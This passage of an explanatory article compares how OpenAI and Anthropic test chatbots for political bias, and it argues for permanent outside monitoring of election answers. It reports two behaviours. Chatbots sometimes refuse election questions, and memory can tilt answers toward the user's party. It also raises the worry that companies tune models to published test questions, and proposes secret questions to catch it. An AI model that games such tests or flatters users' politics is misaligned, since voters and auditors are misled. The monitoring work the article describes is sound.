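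Another OpenAI model then grades each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving a personal opinion, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. Of the older models, GPT-4o scored 0.107 at worst and o3 scored 0.138. GPT-5's scores were about 30 percent lower. Strongly liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than strongly conservative ones did.

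OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. That is a share of all responses, including recipes and computer code. If one response in 100 were about politics, the estimate would allow for bias in up to 1 percent of the political ones.

Anthropic's test uses pairs of requests from opposing sides, such as one to argue for Democratic healthcare policies and one to argue for Republican ones. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score. In a November 2025 test on 1,350 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. In a later system card, which reports a new model's test results, Anthropic gives 98.3 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9 for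 Mythos 5.

The comparison between companies was not quite fair, since Claude had its system prompt and GPT-5 and Gemini did not. A more basic limitation is that the test scores both answers together, while a voter usually reads only one. A model can get full marks for even-handedness by writing two equally one-sided essays. Even Opus 4.1, which acknowledged opposing views most often, did so in only 46 percent of its answers, although many of the prompts asked for a persuasive piece.

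The two companies' tests also don't measure accuracy. OpenAI left out answers that involve web search, which chatbots need for current election news. Anthropic checked separately whether Claude searched the web when asked about the midterms, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 95 percent of the time. Yet in ISD's test, with search switched on, only 64 percent of the same model's English answers were accurate and complete.

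### What can outsiders check?

By asking questions repeatedly, outsiders can check part of each measure:

| Measure | What repeated questions can show | What they can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Links to official sources | How often links appear, and whether they lead to the right state | Whether voters click them |
| Democracy Works data in ChatGPT | Whether answers match the current rules and change when the rules do | Whether an answer came from this data, a web search or training |
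| Limits on voting advice | How often the chatbot names a candidate, including after follow-ups | What the company told the model to do |
| Political even-handedness | Whether opposing requests get similar treatment | Whether the company trained the model on the test questions |
| Bans on election misuse | Whether the chatbot refuses sample requests | How many offenders the company catches |

Some of these checks, including those of Claude's banner and probably of ChatGPT's election data, need the consumer app.

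Outsiders need the companies' cooperation for the last column. In May, the Office of Rep. Lawler (2026) released a letter in which Representatives Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, asked seven AI companies six questions. The questions included which sources the companies train on, how quickly they correct errors about candidates, and whether they would publish any audits of answers about candidates before November. According to a later letter from the Office of Rep. Lawler, the companies' replies acknowledged "the limits of voluntary safeguards".

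### The case for permanent monitoring

Most of the companies' own tests also cover only a single point in time. Anthropic's April figures are for Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, but the company had released newer models by election day. It also regularly edits Claude's system prompt.

Metaxa and Engler argue that researchers should replace occasional audits with permanent monitoring. Their reasons, abbreviated as DEEP, are that chatbots are dynamic, ephemeral, embedded in larger systems and personalized. A useful record should therefore include the text of each answer, the date, the model version, the sources cited, whether the question went through an app or an API, and any information the chatbot had about the user.

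They propose daily or weekly runs on a wide range of topics, covering many models, places and languages. The closest comparison is to the surveys social scientists use to follow the same families or workers for decades. Those surveys are valuable partly because they began before anybody knew which events would matter.

How often chatbots are tested should depend on the question. Weekly testing will catch a new model version soon enough. But if a polling place stays open late because of a power cut, ChatGPT's answer about its hours matters only that evening. A sensible schedule might be weekly for most of the year, daily in the month before the election, and hourly for a few questions on election day.

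Podimata wants a study like the 2024 one for every US election. Metaxa and Engler want records between elections as well. I find their proposal more convincing because a project that starts with the campaign can't show what was normal beforehand. The Observatory's grant ends in January 2027, about a year before the next presidential primaries.

### Cost, access and known questions

A year of weekly monitoring would cost roughly $26,000 at the price per answer that Cen's team paid in 2024, though *LLM Civic Discourse*, a primer on this research, warns that the cost of large studies will at times be prohibitive. The estimate assumes that a team asks six models 500 questions, 20 times each, with no steer, a Republican steer and a Democratic one. That makes 180,000 answers per run, or about 9.4 million a year. Longer answers with web search would cost more, but even at ten times the price the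 total would be about $260,000, not counting staff. Each additional language would cost the same amount again.

Even with funding, access to the apps remains a problem. Metaxa and Engler expect that some AI companies may threaten researchers with legal action, as some social media companies have done, and they want legislators to protect public-interest audits. They also ask AI companies to make research cheaper, but warn against relying on them for data, because social media platforms have repeatedly changed the rules for access.

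Another weakness of a fixed list is that companies can learn the questions. Anthropic has published its test prompts, and anyone can browse the Observatory's dashboard. Even without trying to cheat, engineers naturally fix the bad answers they can see, so answers to published questions could improve faster than answers to other questions.

One remedy is to keep half of the questions secret until after the election. If answers to the public half improved much more than answers to the secret half, that would suggest companies had tuned their models to the published questions. Outsiders would have to trust the team about the secret half until then, which seems reasonable. The secret questions should also resemble what people ask chatbots, which the team would need separate studies of users to find out.

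### Should a chatbot refuse, balance or adapt?

Monitoring can show how a chatbot behaves, but judging that behavior requires a view of how the chatbot should behave. Companies have tried three broad policies for political questions.

For the 2024 election, Google restricted Gemini's responses to election-related questions. A chatbot that declines to answer and sends voters to their election office can't give them a wrong deadline. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology says in CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* that the best thing companies can do is connect people directly to the most important sources. But an election office won't explain where two candidates for the state legislature stand on housing, and a voter who gets no help with that race may skip it or guess.

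OpenAI and Anthropic both count refusals against a model in their bias tests. Bernard questions this, and he has a point, because refusals favor a party only when a chatbot refuses one side's requests more often than the other's. Anthropic could measure that difference directly with its paired prompts.

Balancing means giving everyone the main arguments on each side. It leaves the decision to the voter, and outsiders can check it fairly easily. But it misleads people when the evidence strongly favors one side, as it would if a chatbot gave equal space to the claim that noncitizens vote in large numbers. ISD was right to count rejecting that claim as a success. Anthropic asks Claude to present several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus", but somebody still has to decide which questions lack that consensus.

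Politicians disagree about this. When he was Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey demanded to know whether four companies had trained their chatbots to distort history. His office's press release presents the dispute as censorship of President Trump. A letter from the office of Sen. Markey, a Democrat, argues that Republicans "mistake fact-based outcomes for bias against conservatives".

The companies also have a commercial reason to care about the government's view, because a July 2025 executive order bars federal agencies from buying AI systems that put "ideological agendas" ahead of truthfulness and accuracy (Fortune, 2025). xAI markets bluntness as fairness, and promoted Grok 4.20 as a chatbot that doesn't equivocate (Miller, 2026, *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*).

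Metaxa and Engler doubt that neutrality serves the public. They argue that misinformation is more common in right-leaning political discussion, and cite research in which training models to be truthful made them lean left. If they are right, a company that forces its model back to the center could make it less accurate. The argument is strong for factual claims but much weaker for questions that facts alone don't settle, such as how high taxes should be.

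Voters may want a chatbot to adapt to them. Someone worried about drug prices doesn't want an essay on 17 issues, and a good human adviser would first ask what they cared about. But voters may not know the chatbot has adapted. If it remembers last month's conversation about hunting and gives a voter the conservative case on gun control, they may mistake it for a neutral summary, unlike someone who had asked for that side.

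Cen's idea of starting with a generic answer would keep most of the benefit, because voters could still ask for a tailored one. It would also give monitors a clear standard, that first answers to Republicans and Democrats should differ no more than repeated answers to the same person. ChatGPT would probably have narrowly missed that standard in the Princeton audit, where memory moved its answers slightly toward the user's party.
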